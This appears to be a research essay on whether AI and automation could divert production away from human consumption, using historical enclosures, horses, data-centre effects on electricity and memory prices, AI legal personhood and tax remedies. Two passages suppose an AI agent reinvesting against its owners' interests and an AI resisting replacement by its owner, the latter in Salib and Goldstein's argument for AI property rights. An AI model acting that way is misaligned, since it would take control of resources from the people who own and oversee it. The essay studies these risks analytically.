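Coal use per person doubled about every fifty years, so people had generations to adjust. People would have far less time if the machines using energy doubled in number every year.

### Land taken for sheep

Thomas More complained in *Utopia* (1516) that sheep were eating men. Wool sold well, and one shepherd could manage land that several families had ploughed. Some landlords therefore hedged in the fields, turned them into pasture and evicted the tenants. From 1489 onwards, Parliament passed laws against emptying villages, but they had little effect.

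More's complaint was true of some villages, particularly in the Midlands, but probably not of England as a whole. In 1903 the historian Edwin Gay estimated that these enclosures affected less than 3% of the land in 24 counties between 1455 and 1607. Christopher Dyer and others later found that many villages had been losing people since the Black Death, long before sheep replaced the last villagers. Enclosure hurt the families who lost their farms, but it affected too little land to cause a general shortage of food.

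Between 1750 and 1850, Parliament authorised the enclosure of about another fifth of England, for crops as well as sheep. In 1911 J. L. and Barbara Hammond called this the robbery of the rural poor. J. D. Chambers replied in 1953 that enclosed villages needed more workers and that their populations kept growing. Much of the later dispute is about common land, where some villagers could graze a cow and gather fuel. Jane Humphries argued that a cow could be worth nearly half of a labourer's wage, while Leigh Shaw-Taylor found that few labourers still had grazing rights to lose.

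Historians also disagree about what the country gained from enclosure. Robert Allen concluded that it did little for efficiency and mainly moved income from tenant farmers to landlords, who could charge higher rents. More recently, Leander Heldring, James Robinson and Sebastian Vollmer found that enclosure substantially raised crop yields but also made landholding more unequal.

Landlords in the Highlands indisputably displaced people on a large scale. Between about 1760 and 1860 they removed tenants from inland valleys and let the land to sheep farmers, who paid much higher rents. The Sutherland estate alone removed an estimated 6,000 to 10,000 people between 1807 and 1821. It moved most of them to small plots on the coast, and its agents burned houses so that the tenants couldn't return.

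At first many Highland landlords wanted to keep their tenants nearby. They needed workers to burn seaweed for kelp, an ash used to make soap and glass, and they supported an 1803 law that made emigration more expensive. When kelp prices collapsed in the 1820s, the same landowning class began to see the tenants as a burden. After potato blight struck in 1846, many landlords paid people to emigrate or forced them to. The landlords lost their reason to keep people on the land when they no longer needed their labour, which is close to what Kulveit and colleagues fear from automation.

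John Prebble's popular history of 1963 blames the Highland clearances on the landlords' greed, and James Hunter also mainly blames the landlords' decisions. Eric Richards and Tom Devine accept that many evictions were cruel, but argue that a growing population that lived largely on potatoes could not have stayed on such poor land indefinitely. The population of the Highlands as a whole kept rising until the 1840s despite the clearances. Devine adds that landlords in the Lowlands also removed many people, with less protest, partly because growing towns nearby had work for them. After full automation, towns would not have work for displaced people.

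In both England and the Highlands, the land still produced wool and mutton for people to consume, but those people were no longer the families who had lived on it, because the customers for wool could pay more. Many Highlanders believed that generations of occupation gave them a right to stay, but under the law the land belonged to the landlord.

### Draught animals, a form of capital that eats

Farmers kept horses to help grow crops, and the horses ate part of the harvest. An American farm horse needed about three acres of cropland a year, according to *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001). In 1915, when this use of land peaked, horses and mules ate the crops from 93 million acres. From 1880 to 1920, they took about 27% of the cropland Americans harvested, including 5% for animals in cities and mines. Farm horses and mules also grazed about 80 million acres of pasture.

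Feeding so much of the harvest to animals didn't leave Americans hungry. Most farmers owned their horses, and it made sense to feed one only if it added more to the farm's output than it ate. Cropland also kept expanding until 1920 as settlers moved west. The United States had taken much of the new land from Native Americans through war and coerced treaties. Comparing what horses ate with what they produced doesn't account for that loss.

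Tractors ran on oil, so they freed the land that had grown feed for horses and mules. By 1960 these animals needed only 5 million acres of crops, although the total pulling power on farms had more than quadrupled since 1910. The freed cropland equalled two-thirds of the land harvested in 1920 in the territory of the Louisiana Purchase, the area west of the Mississippi that the United States bought from France in 1803. Farmers used it to produce food and fibre for people.

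Olmstead and Rhode think the extra land almost surely pushed down crop and livestock prices and contributed to the farm crisis between the wars. Lower prices helped shoppers but reduced what farmers earned from their produce. By 1960 tractors were also saving the labour of about 1.7 million farm workers.

The number of horses and mules grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, even though railways were replacing stagecoaches, as Brynjolfsson and McAfee note in *Labor in the Second Machine Age*. By 1960 only about three million were left. Many probably died of old age and were not replaced, but others became pet food. Between 1948 and 1958, according to *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959), federally inspected slaughterhouses killed about 40 horses and mules for every 100 by which the number on farms fell.

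The horse population had recovered to 5.3 million by 1999. Almost all of these horses were for recreation, so their owners fed them because they enjoyed having them.

### Leontief's comparison of workers with horses

The economist Wassily Leontief thought that human labor might decline as horse labor had, a comparison that *Learning (more) from horse employment history* traces to 1966. In 1982 he wrote that there were "reasons to believe human labor will not retain this status" as the main factor of production, in a passage that Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) reprints. In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), he predicted that people's role in production would shrink as the role of horses had.

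Leontief (1979), in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, also used horses to point out that rising output per worker doesn't by itself show that workers are becoming more valuable. Suppose a district harvests 1,000 tonnes of grain with 100 horses, and later harvests the same amount with tractors and only 10 horses. Output per horse has risen from 10 tonnes to 100, even though horses have become nearly useless.

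For a while events seemed to support Leontief. American unemployment had been rising from one business cycle to the next, and it passed 10% in 1982, but then the upward trend ended. *The Race Between Man and Machine* attributes this to technology also creating new and more complex tasks, in which people, unlike horses, have an advantage over machines. This is a good explanation for why machines have not so far replaced workers as they replaced horses. New tasks would not protect workers under full automation, because machines could do those tasks too.

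The main weakness of comparing workers to horses is that horses owned nothing. Once a tractor could do the work for less, a horse had no claim on the three acres that had fed it, but a person who owned three acres, or shares in a tractor company, would still have an income. Leontief wrote that "human beings are not horses" because they can reason and vote, and he wanted government to shorten the working week and support family incomes.

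Landlords in the Highlands replaced people with sheep. The tenants didn't own the land, and hardly any of them could vote. Many of the remaining smallholders, known as crofters, gained the vote in 1884, and in 1886 Parliament gave them secure tenure and a way to challenge their rents. The Highlanders' history is a better guide than that of horses to what could happen to people whose labour nobody needs, and it suggests that property and votes protect such people.

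### When a new use of a fixed input harms other users

The cases fit a general rule that a new use of a fixed input harms the input's existing users if they don't own it and demand for it grows faster than supply.

Suppose a country produces 100 units of energy a year. Households spend $80 on it and firms spend $20 to run machines, so the price is $1 a unit and households get 80 units. Then firms become able to spend $120. The table shows what happens if households' spending on energy stays at $80.

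| Case | Supply | Price per unit | Households get | Firms get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | $1.00 | 80 | 20 |
| Supply hardly grows | 110 | $1.82 | 44 | 66 |
| Supply keeps up with demand | 200 | $1.00 | 80 | 120 |
| Supply outruns demand | 400 | $0.50 | 160 | 240 |

In the second row, households lose almost half of their energy even though they spend as much as before and the country produces more. To keep using 80 units, they would have to leave firms only 30. Firms would pay up to $4 a unit for those 30, so households would have to match that price and spend $320 instead of $80.

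If households own the energy supply, they can keep 80 units for themselves and sell the other 30 to firms for $120. Before the change, they would have earned only $20 from their energy sales. The shortage makes these owners richer without reducing the energy they use, while other households lose nearly half of theirs.

Coal and the cropland that tractors freed resemble the last row. The Highlands resemble the second row, because tenants couldn't match the rents that sheep farmers offered. The American farmers who fed much of their crops to horses were in the owners' position, since they decided how much the horses got.

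### Telling which case AI resembles

The share of energy that goes to machines is a poor warning sign that production is shifting away from human consumption. In Wrigley's estimates, the share of all energy use that went to people's food fell from 23% in the 1560s to 4% in the 1850s, mainly because coal use grew so much.

A more useful comparison is between the prices of electricity, food and housing and the incomes of people who own little. If AI were like coal, these prices would fall relative to those incomes, or at least not rise, even as machines used far more energy. Household electricity bills in places with many new data centres are an early test. A brief rise would not prove much, because power stations take years to build. If bills kept rising after investors had time to add capacity, that would suggest that the supply of electricity was fixed or that something was preventing them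 from adding more.

Land will probably limit energy less than it did in the organic economy. Solar panels turn about 20% of the sunlight that hits them into electricity, so panels covering half a hectare would supply about 5,000 gigajoules a year, using Warde's figure for sunlight. That is a hundred times as much energy as plants would capture on the whole hectare. But if a machine economy's energy use doubled every year, it would grow a hundredfold in less than seven years. Solar power would therefore make a conflict over land much less likely if machines multiplied slowly, but would only postpone it if they multiplied as fast as some growth models allow.

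The owners of land and power stations would gain from any shortage, so the effect on ordinary households also depends on how much of both they own, directly or through pension funds and the state. Rising land prices would make a family that owned its home richer on paper without forcing it to move. A family that rented could be forced out, as the Highland tenants were, unless its income rose as fast as the rent or the law limited what the landlord could charge.

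## What the AI investment boom takes from households now

American companies are putting hundreds of billions of dollars a year into data centres, yet households still consume about the same share of output. The boom has so far drawn mostly on foreign factories and on money and labour that might have gone into other investment. Households do pay more for devices that contain memory chips and, in some regions, for electricity, but these losses are harder to see in national totals.

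### How large the boom is

The national accounts don't report AI separately, so its share of output has to be estimated. At the start of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend a combined total of roughly $650 billion on buildings and equipment that year. Household consumption was $22.25 trillion, or about 68% of output, which puts total output at about $33 trillion and the planned spending at about 2% of it.

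That total includes warehouses and sites in other countries. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, by Federal Reserve economists Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), reports that servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of property and equipment at Amazon, consistently the largest spender, at the end of 2025. But the total leaves out smaller builders and the data centres that the four companies rent. A broader measure, all business investment in computers, related equipment and software, was about 4% of output in early 2025, though much of that had nothing to do with AI. Both figures are far below the 15% to 24% of world output that the imaginary planner in Epoch AI's model would invest.

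AI accounts for a much larger share of the growth in output than of output itself. If spending on something rises from 1% to 2% of output within a year, it adds about a percentage point to growth, even though everything else still makes up 98% of output. Imported servers complicate the calculation because they add to investment but not to GDP.

Soto and colleagues estimate AI's contribution to GDP growth by adding up the growth in spending on software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then subtracting net imports of computers and parts, scaled down to allow for those that households buy. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports that, by this method, AI spending contributed about 0.73 percentage points of the 2.1% annual growth rate in the first quarter of 2026, after subtracting 0.45 points for imports. Without that subtraction, AI would seem to account for more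 than half of growth instead of about a third. The corrected figure is still rough because it includes ordinary office software and power lines for other industries but leaves out networking equipment.

Estimates for 2025 vary even more. Gizmodo's *AI Added Basically Zero to US Economic Growth Last Year* quotes the economist Jason Furman's calculation that computing equipment and software produced 92% of growth in the first half of the year. Economists at the St Louis Fed put AI's contribution at 39% in the third quarter, while Jan Hatzius of Goldman Sachs put it at "basically zero" for the whole year. These estimates cover different periods and categories, and Furman did not subtract imports.

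### Whether it has come out of consumption

Household consumption was 68.27% of total output in September 2024 and 68.18% a year later, according to YCharts. The share seems to have hardly moved since. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that consumer spending grew at an annual rate of 3.8% after inflation in the first official estimate for the third quarter of 2026. Adding consumer price inflation of 2.1% gives growth of about 6% in money terms. Total output grew by 5.6% on the same basis, so the consumption share rose by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The Bureau of Economic Analysis later revised both spending and output upwards.

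Households are also consuming more in absolute terms, though growth has slowed. Real consumption grew by 3.1% in the year to the first quarter of 2025 and by 2.3% the following year, according to FRED's *Real Personal Consumption Expenditures*.

Some of the machines are imported. A server made in Asia uses labour and factory space there, so Americans don't have to consume less in the year it arrives. But the country borrows or sells assets to pay for it, which leaves Americans less to consume later. *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker, 2026) puts the trade deficit at $1.32 trillion a year after inflation, close to a record, mainly because of chips and related products. Sales of AI services to foreigners offset little of this so far. The ING economist James Knightley puts American exports of computer services, which include foreigners' AI subscriptions, at only about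 $22 billion a year, against imports of $19 billion.

Other investment has also fallen or stalled. Baker reports that spending on structures other than data centres has fallen since the start of 2025, and that businesses in several parts of the country can't find construction workers. Data centres are only one cause of that shortage, which deportations have made worse. Real spending on equipment unrelated to AI has barely risen in two years.

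Housing matters most to families, but the evidence that the AI boom has reduced it is weaker. Rainey attributes the third-quarter fall in home building to data centres, whereas Wiseman (2026), in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, blames high mortgage rates. Both could be right if AI companies' borrowing pushed up interest rates. Baker says AI spending is usually blamed for most of the past year's one-percentage-point rise in the yield on ten-year government bonds, but he suspects the yield rose because investors expect the Federal Reserve to keep rates higher.

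The timing doesn't fully fit either. Home building has fallen in six of the last seven quarters, but most of the past year's rise in mortgage rates came in the two months to the end of October. Housing vacancies also rose in the third quarter, so builders may have faced weak demand as well as a shortage of workers. Comparing building wages and housing starts in similar towns with and without data-centre projects would give better evidence. If data centres are displacing homes, the effect won't appear in the consumption share for years, because the national accounts record a house as investment when it is built and as consumption only while people live in it.

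The boom may even be supporting consumption. Total wages rose by only 0.6% after inflation over the past year, and Baker thinks richer households are spending some of their stock market gains. That makes average consumption a poor guide to how people without shares are doing.

Spending also stalled after inflation in September, according to Lichtenberg, and in October, according to Brown (2026) in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*. But personal income rose by 0.7% in October, and the saving rate rose from 3.6% to 4.1%, so people were saving more of a larger income. Two months are too few to establish a trend.

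### Electricity use and household bills

Data centres used about 4.5% of American electricity in 2024, more than double what they had used five years earlier. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) cites a projection that their share will reach 9% to 17% by 2030. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's central projection for that year is 11.8%, with a range of 9.5% to 15.3%.

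More demand for electricity can lower household bills because much of a grid's cost is fixed. Suppose a grid costs $6 billion a year to maintain and sells 100 billion kilowatt-hours, each of which requires 4 cents of fuel. Customers pay 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If data centres buy another 20 billion and the grid has room for them, the price drops to 9 cents. If serving them also requires $2 billion a year for new lines and plants and raises fuel costs to 4.5 cents, the price rises to about 11.2 cents.

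Studies disagree about which of these has happened, and they used different methods. Watten and colleagues compared states, using a 1947 plan for the interstate highways to predict where data centres would go. Data centres need fibre-optic cables, which tend to follow the highways, and the planners could not have been responding to today's electricity prices. MIT researchers used data on individual utilities, according to EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026). A team from Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania matched 385 data centres to the utilities serving them and estimated what prices would have been without the data centres, according to Nordqvist's *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices* (2026). Rutgers Policy Lab (2026) compared ZIP codes that had similar bills before a data centre opened.

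| Study | Data | Estimated effect on households |
|---|---|---|
| Watten and colleagues | States, 2015–2024 | Prices 3.5% lower for each doubling of data-centre capacity |
| MIT, in EconoTimes | Utilities, 2010–2024 | Prices 2.1% higher |
| Harvard and Pennsylvania, in Nordqvist | 42 utilities, 2020–2025 | 0.17 cents more per kilowatt-hour, about 4% of the total price rise |
| Rutgers Policy Lab | Bills by ZIP code | $0.90 more a month, not statistically significant |

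The finding of lower prices is the least secure. The estimate relies on a 1947 highway plan, which doesn't change from year to year, so the method has to compare states with each other. Any lasting difference between those states could distort the result. The plan is also a weak predictor of data centres over the full period. The effect halves when the sample starts in 2019, and year-to-year changes show no effect. Two of the three authors work for EPRI, a research institute that gets much of its funding from utilities.

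The other three teams found small increases, from about $1 to $4 for a household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month. Some customers fared worse than the average. The MIT team found a rise of 5.6% for customers of investor-owned utilities and none for customers of cooperatives. The Harvard and Pennsylvania team found an increase from data centres that rent out space, but none from the big technology companies' own data centres.

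But these studies cover a period when most grids still had some spare capacity. Household electricity rates roughly tracked inflation from 2019 to 2024, then rose 6% in 2025, according to Latitude Media's *Studies say data centers don't raise rates. Does it matter?*.

The strain is clearest in PJM, the grid that serves all or part of 13 states between New Jersey and Illinois. PJM pays power stations in advance to be available when it needs them. It sets the payment by auction, so the price rises when demand grows faster than supply. The price per megawatt per day rose from $28.92 for 2024–25 to $269.92 for 2025–26, and to $325 for 2028–29, according to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJMs Capacity Market* (2026). Price caps kept it from rising further in the last three auctions. PJM's independent market monitor told Utility Dive that data centres were responsible for $29.4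 billion, or 46%, of the charges from the last four auctions. Those charges run until 2029, so many have yet to reach household bills.

Regulators also decide who pays for new power lines. Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell studied four major grids and found that data centres paid 38% of the $8.25 billion in infrastructure costs linked to their growth in 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Cornell Study* (2026). Residents paid most of the other $5.13 billion. Split equally, that would be about $40 a year for each American household, but CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* (2026) reports that poorer rural households bore a disproportionate share.

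### What bills could look like by 2030

In *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026) used a model to estimate that Texas households would pay 1.64 cents more per kilowatt-hour from May to October if developers built all 371 data-centre projects announced for 2030. That is about $16 a month for a household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours. New power lines account for only about a third of the increase. The rest comes from higher wholesale prices, which apply to all the electricity a household buys, not just the extra electricity that data centres need.

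Developers won't build everything they announce, but the increase wouldn't shrink in proportion. If they built only a quarter of the projects, the wholesale part of the increase would be 0.67 cents, compared with 1.12 cents if they built them all. Letting companies build gas plants next to the data centres would help more, cutting the whole increase to 0.92 cents.

For the country as a whole, *Processing Power* (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026) ranks power stations from cheapest to most expensive and calculates, hour by hour, which ones would run with and without data centres. In March, it found that data centres had already raised wholesale prices by 2% to 6%, and that the effect could reach 20% to 50% by 2028. In October, EconoTimes reported different results from the same Dallas Fed research, with increases of 6.9% by 2025 and 12.3% by 2028 in the preferred case. The forecasts are only a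 rough guide because they changed so much in seven months. The October results also suggest that about half of the extra money paid to generators goes to plants that would have run anyway, so the owners of existing power stations gain from the shortage.

### Memory chips

AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers make by stacking memory chips. Making a given amount takes about three times as much factory capacity as making the same amount of the ordinary memory in phones and laptops. If a manufacturer that can make 100 units of ordinary memory switches 30% of its capacity to high-bandwidth memory, it makes 70 units of ordinary memory and 10 units of high-bandwidth memory.

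Samsung and SK Hynix make roughly 70% of the world's main type of working memory. Soto and colleagues describe high-bandwidth memory as an increasingly binding constraint on AI, but the makers don't publish how much capacity they have moved to it. In December 2025 Micron, the third large producer, announced that it would close Crucial, its decades-old consumer memory brand, to free up supply for larger customers.

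Devices soon cost more. Raspberry Pi, a British company that makes small, cheap computers, raised the price of its 16-gigabyte model from $120 to $205 in two steps between December 2025 and February 2026, and blamed the cost of memory. This is an extreme case because memory makes up a large part of such a computer's production cost. In February 2026 the research firm IDC expected the average smartphone to cost about 14% more that year and sales to fall by about 13%. According to Baker, prices for computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter after falling for decades, though much of that equipment is servers.

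The fall in phone purchases is a more direct loss of consumption than anything in the housing figures, but it is small. Someone who replaces a $500 phone every three years would pay about $23 more a year. New memory factories take several years to build. If prices come back down once they open, that would be good evidence that the shortage was temporary.

### Whom the machines serve

One objection is that companies build these machines to sell services to people. The St. Louis Fed's *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (2026) reports that 55% of Americans and 37% of American workers were using generative AI by August 2025. OpenAI's researchers found in 2025 that more than 70% of messages on ChatGPT's consumer plans were unrelated to work.

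However, the number of users is a poor measure of computing use. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, but only about $2 billion of that went to running models for customers. The other $5 billion went to training and research, mostly for experiments rather than the final training of released models.

The split of the rest between consumers and businesses varies by company. In 2025 OpenAI got about 70% of its revenue from consumers, while Anthropic got about 80% from businesses. The table combines these figures with two assumed shares for training and research. The first, 70%, is close to OpenAI's share in 2024. The second, 40%, allows for the growth in use since then.

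| Training and research | Customers | Serving consumers | Serving firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Mostly consumers | 21% | 9% |
| 70% | Mostly firms | 6% | 24% |
| 40% | Mostly consumers | 42% | 18% |
| 40% | Mostly firms | 12% | 48% |

Between about 5% and 40% of AI companies' computing directly serves consumers. The range is wide because Epoch AI's figures cover only one company two years ago, and revenue is a rough proxy for computing, since most ChatGPT users pay nothing. The table also leaves out the large amount of computing that Google and Meta use to rank posts and choose advertisements.

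People could still benefit a lot from the machines if the direct share were low, because a hospital or supermarket that uses AI serves households, and training is an investment in services that people may use later. Research aimed at making AI better at AI research is the nearest thing to machines producing for machines. OpenAI's 2024 accounts would look much the same whether that research was a step towards better products or had become a goal in itself.

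### A boom that still needs investors

On 5 November 2026 the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, fell by 5.5%, leaving it about 12% below its October record. *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (Reuters, 2026) reported that investors were worried about how companies would finance AI spending, what that spending would earn, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction. An index of chipmakers lost a quarter of its value over October and November.

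The investors who sold shares were asking whether anybody would eventually pay for what the data centres produce, which is how people behave when they invest in order to spend later. Investors who wanted machines for their own sake would have had little reason to sell. But the sellers don't decide what gets built. The largest companies can pay for much of their construction out of profits, and Meta's founder controls the shareholder vote. Whether these companies are accumulating machines for their own sake will therefore be clearer from what they build if returns disappoint than from their share prices.

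A longer fall in share prices could also reduce consumption, if Baker is right that richer households have been spending their gains. AI investment and household spending would then fall together, rather than one displacing the other.

A real shift would show up slowly in household consumption's share of output. If AI investment doubled from 2% to 4% of output and the entire increase came out of household consumption, the share would fall from about 68% to 66%, which is still above its long-run average. Electricity and memory prices should respond much sooner, but they can't be used to tell whether the machines consuming that electricity and memory will end up serving people.

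## Who owns the machines, and whether law and taxes can keep the aim human

People could own every machine and still get little from them if they couldn't make the companies that run the machines pay out. The growth models in which consumption soars assume that households can turn wealth into goods whenever they like. That depends on company law, taxes and governments, all of which could change as machines replace workers.

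### How owners could keep their shares and lose control

Shareholders elect a company's directors, but someone with a thousandth of the shares gets only a thousandth of the benefit from supervising them, so few small shareholders do. In 1932 Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means estimated that managers effectively controlled 44% of the 200 largest American companies outside finance. Most large companies kept paying dividends, partly because managers who neglected their shareholders risked lawsuits and, later, takeovers.

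Companies that own each other can escape some of this pressure. Suppose four companies each own 20% of each of the other three, and people own the remaining 40% of each. If the companies paid out all their profits, every dollar would eventually reach people, because each company would pass on the dividends it received. But the managers of the other three companies would cast 60% of the votes in each one, so the four groups of managers could keep one another in office and never pay a dividend.

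A trust can exist without human beneficiaries. In 2022 the family that founded the clothing company Patagonia gave all the company's voting shares to a trust meant to keep the company to its environmental aims. That is a human purpose, and people run the trust. But a founder could also set up a trust whose purpose was to increase its own holdings, and some American states let trusts last forever.

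An AI agent that controls a company's spending could direct production away from human consumption without owning anything. If its instructions are to maximise long-term value, it can nearly always give a reason to reinvest rather than pay owners, and owners who can't follow its reasoning can't tell whether the reason is good. A law that made companies pay out a fixed part of their assets each year would protect owners without requiring them to judge the agent's reasons.

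### What the law now says about machines as owners

AI systems are currently the property of the companies that make them (Salib and Goldstein, *AI Rights for Human Safety*, 2026), and they can't own anything or enforce a contract. Several American states have passed laws to keep AI systems from gaining these rights. Idaho was the first, in 2022, after a legislator warned of orangutans with legal rights and trees that own themselves (Liebman, *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, 2026). North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024.

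*Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts bills in twelve states and lists Tennessee among the states that have passed one. Tennessee's House voted for its bill 93 to 2, according to AI Law Wiki's *State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026). The post attributes the bills to religious belief, concern for children, and fear that companies will blame their software for harm. Both the post and The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) treat the bills as premature.

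Banning legal personhood for AI systems does little to stop them from running companies, because a company is already a legal person and can own the machines itself. A bill in Ohio would go further by denying AI systems legal rights as managers as well as property owners, according to *Most states are regulating AI despite President Trump's opposition to state-level laws*.

Delaware, where many large American companies register, is considering the opposite course. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* reports that the state's proposed "artificial intelligence company" could hold and sell property, take on obligations and go to court, all at the direction of an AI agent. Supporters, writing in Fortune (2026), argue that a ban wouldn't work and that a legal identity would give courts someone to hold responsible. The plan was still a proposal in November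 2026, and the chairman of the U.S. House Oversight Committee had asked the state for documents about it.

Each AI-run company would have one human or corporate member as its owner, according to The Innovation Attorney's *Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company*. If two such companies could each be the other's member, no person would own either. Requiring every chain of ownership to end with a human being would prevent this.

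Liability is a more immediate problem. Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) summarises a paper in which Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank points out that AI entities cost almost nothing to create. An owner could therefore split a risky business among thousands of them and keep the profits, while each entity had too little money to compensate anyone it harmed.

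### The case for letting AI systems own property

Salib and Goldstein want AI systems to have the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, mainly to protect humans. They imagine a capable AI system whose goals only partly match its owner's. The owner would gain by replacing it with a better-matched one, and the AI, expecting this, would have reason to resist. Each side then does best by disabling the other first, even though both would be better off at peace.

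Trade could change that calculation. Suppose one side could seize 100 units of wealth by attacking, or earn 10 units a year by trading. After ten years, it would have earned as much from trade as from an attack, and it would keep earning. Contracts make such trade possible by letting each side rely on the other to deliver. Salib and Goldstein think a right not to be switched off wouldn't be enough by itself, because people couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AI systems grew more powerful.

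The argument depends on people having something to sell. If trade with people were worth only 1 unit a year to the AI system, trading would take a century to match what the system would gain by attacking. Salib and Goldstein reply that AI labour may become so valuable that leaving some tasks to people makes economic sense, even if machines could do them better. That might keep trade going, but it wouldn't guarantee people a wage that covers food.

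In Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, Salib and Goldstein also make an economic case for AI rights. Workers who can't keep what they earn have little reason to work hard or invent things, and the two expect the same of AI systems with goals of their own. They cite a study finding that abolishing serfdom raised Russia's GDP by nearly 18%. They argue that even if AI systems with rights consumed half of all resources, people would be better off because faster growth would eventually more than double output.

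How long people would take to catch up depends on how much faster the economy grew. If rights raised growth from 10% to 12% a year, people would be worse off for about 39 years. If growth rose to 20%, they would catch up in eight years. A one-time gain of 18%, like Russia's, would never be enough, because people's half would be only 59% of the original output. AI systems also probably don't need wages to work hard, since developers can train them to. And the AI share need not stay at half. If AI systems saved more than people did, their share would keep growing, and they could outbid people for land and energy.

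Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, oppose companies run only by machines and almost any rights for AI systems, because they expect each right to lead to more until people lose control. They want every AI system to be controlled by a human and listed in a public register. Their prediction that one right would lead to others is hard to test, but property rights would be hard to take back from AI systems that had used them to grow rich.

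Salib and Goldstein propose addressing the resulting inequality by taxing AI wealth like any other wealth. That may be sound economics, but it depends on people still controlling the government that collects the tax.

### Korinek's three remedies

Korinek proposes three ways to protect people if machines compete with them for something scarce, such as land or energy. The government could pay everyone enough to live on, reserve some property for humans, or steer technology in directions that help people.

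A subsistence income works only if it keeps up with prices. When firms' demand for energy surged in the earlier example, households would have had to spend four times as much to buy the same amount. The government would have to link payments to the price of necessities or supply them directly. Korinek notes that better technology could also make subsistence cheaper.

Reserved property protects people from rising prices because they own the scarce thing themselves. Korinek calls these property rights "restricted", presumably because owners who could sell freely might eventually sell everything to machines. Native American reservations show how such a reserve can fail. From 1887 the United States divided many of them into family plots, which owners could sell after a period of protection. By 1934 Native landholdings had fallen from about 138 million acres to 48 million. Most of the loss came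 from land that the government declared surplus, but many families also sold or lost their plots once the protection ended. Reserved land therefore needs both a limit on sales and a government that respects the reserve.

Steering means encouraging inventions that make workers more valuable, for example by taxing robots that replace them. Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz have since concluded that this stops working once human labour has lost most of its value. After that, governments could still favour inventions that make food, housing and medicine cheaper.

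*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) also proposes capping total resource use. A cap alone wouldn't protect households, because machines could still outbid them for the resources it allowed.

### Shares for everyone

A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund. Norway's, which invests the country's oil money, is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. A similar fund could buy shares in AI companies and pay everyone a dividend, so people's income would rise as wages fell.

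To keep its share of capital, such a fund would have to save about as much of its earnings as private owners do. Suppose capital earns 20% a year, private owners' wealth grows by 14% a year, and the fund starts with 10% of all capital. If the fund pays out everything it earns, its share falls below 1% within 20 years. If it pays out only 4% of its value each year, its share rises to about 14% over the same period. People's annual payments would be a fifth as large at first, but larger after 11 years. Voters would have to accept the smaller payments until then.

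Alaska is a test of whether governments keep such promises. The state has no income tax, relies largely on oil and investments, and has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. But since 2016 it has paid less than the formula in its own law prescribes, and in 2017 its supreme court ruled that legislators could do this. Residents still receive a dividend every year, but politicians choose the amount, which was $1,000 in 2025.

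Governments could instead give people shares directly. Russia did something similar in 1992, giving citizens vouchers to exchange for shares in state companies, but many people needed cash and soon sold their vouchers. Companies could also promise to share exceptional profits, but they can go back on that promise. OpenAI capped its investors' returns so that any excess would benefit humanity, then dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025.

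Both funds and shares give people income more reliably than they give them control. Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, but these are spread over thousands of companies, so it has little influence over what any of them builds.

### Taxing spending instead of wages

Korinek and Lockwood's *Public finance in the age of AI* (2026) examines how governments could raise money as AI replaces workers. They expect two stages. In the first, wages shrink but people still account for most consumption. In the second, AI systems use a growing share of output for their own purposes.

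Their model gives the most that a government can collect by taxing wages:

maximum revenue ÷ output = s ÷ (1 + ε × s)

Here s is the labour share, and ε measures how strongly people cut their working hours when they keep less of their pay. If ε is 0.5, the most a wage tax can raise is 46% of output at a labour share of 60%, but 4.9% at a labour share of 5%. American governments collect about 25% of output in tax. At the same ε, a wage tax could not raise that much if the labour share fell below 29%.

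Korinek and Lockwood would shift to taxing consumption. A rate of 37.5% would replace all current American taxes. It would have the same effect as a 27% tax on wages plus a one-time 27% tax on existing wealth. Unlike a tax on profits, it doesn't discourage saving, because people pay the same rate whether they spend now or later. For the same reason, the tax should apply when a household pays for a robot cleaner or a chatbot, but not when a firm buys robots or computing power to produce something else.

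In a version of the model without labour, the government could make everyone's consumption almost equal without slowing growth by taxing consumption at an extremely high rate and sharing out the proceeds. In practice, tax evasion and home production would prevent this. Robots could make home production much easier, and an owner whose robots grew food or built a yacht would have made no purchase for the government to tax.

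Accumulators can also avoid a consumption tax for as long as they don't spend. The tax becomes less effective as production shifts away from human consumption. If consumption fell to 10% of output, raising revenue equal to 25% of output would require a tax rate of 250%.

### Taxing AI systems as a harvest

For the second stage, Korinek and Lockwood imagine that one AI entity owns all the capital. It spends part of its output on its own goals, which do nothing for people, and reinvests the rest. People live entirely on a tax on its capital. If the government taxes more now, less capital is left to grow and be taxed later.

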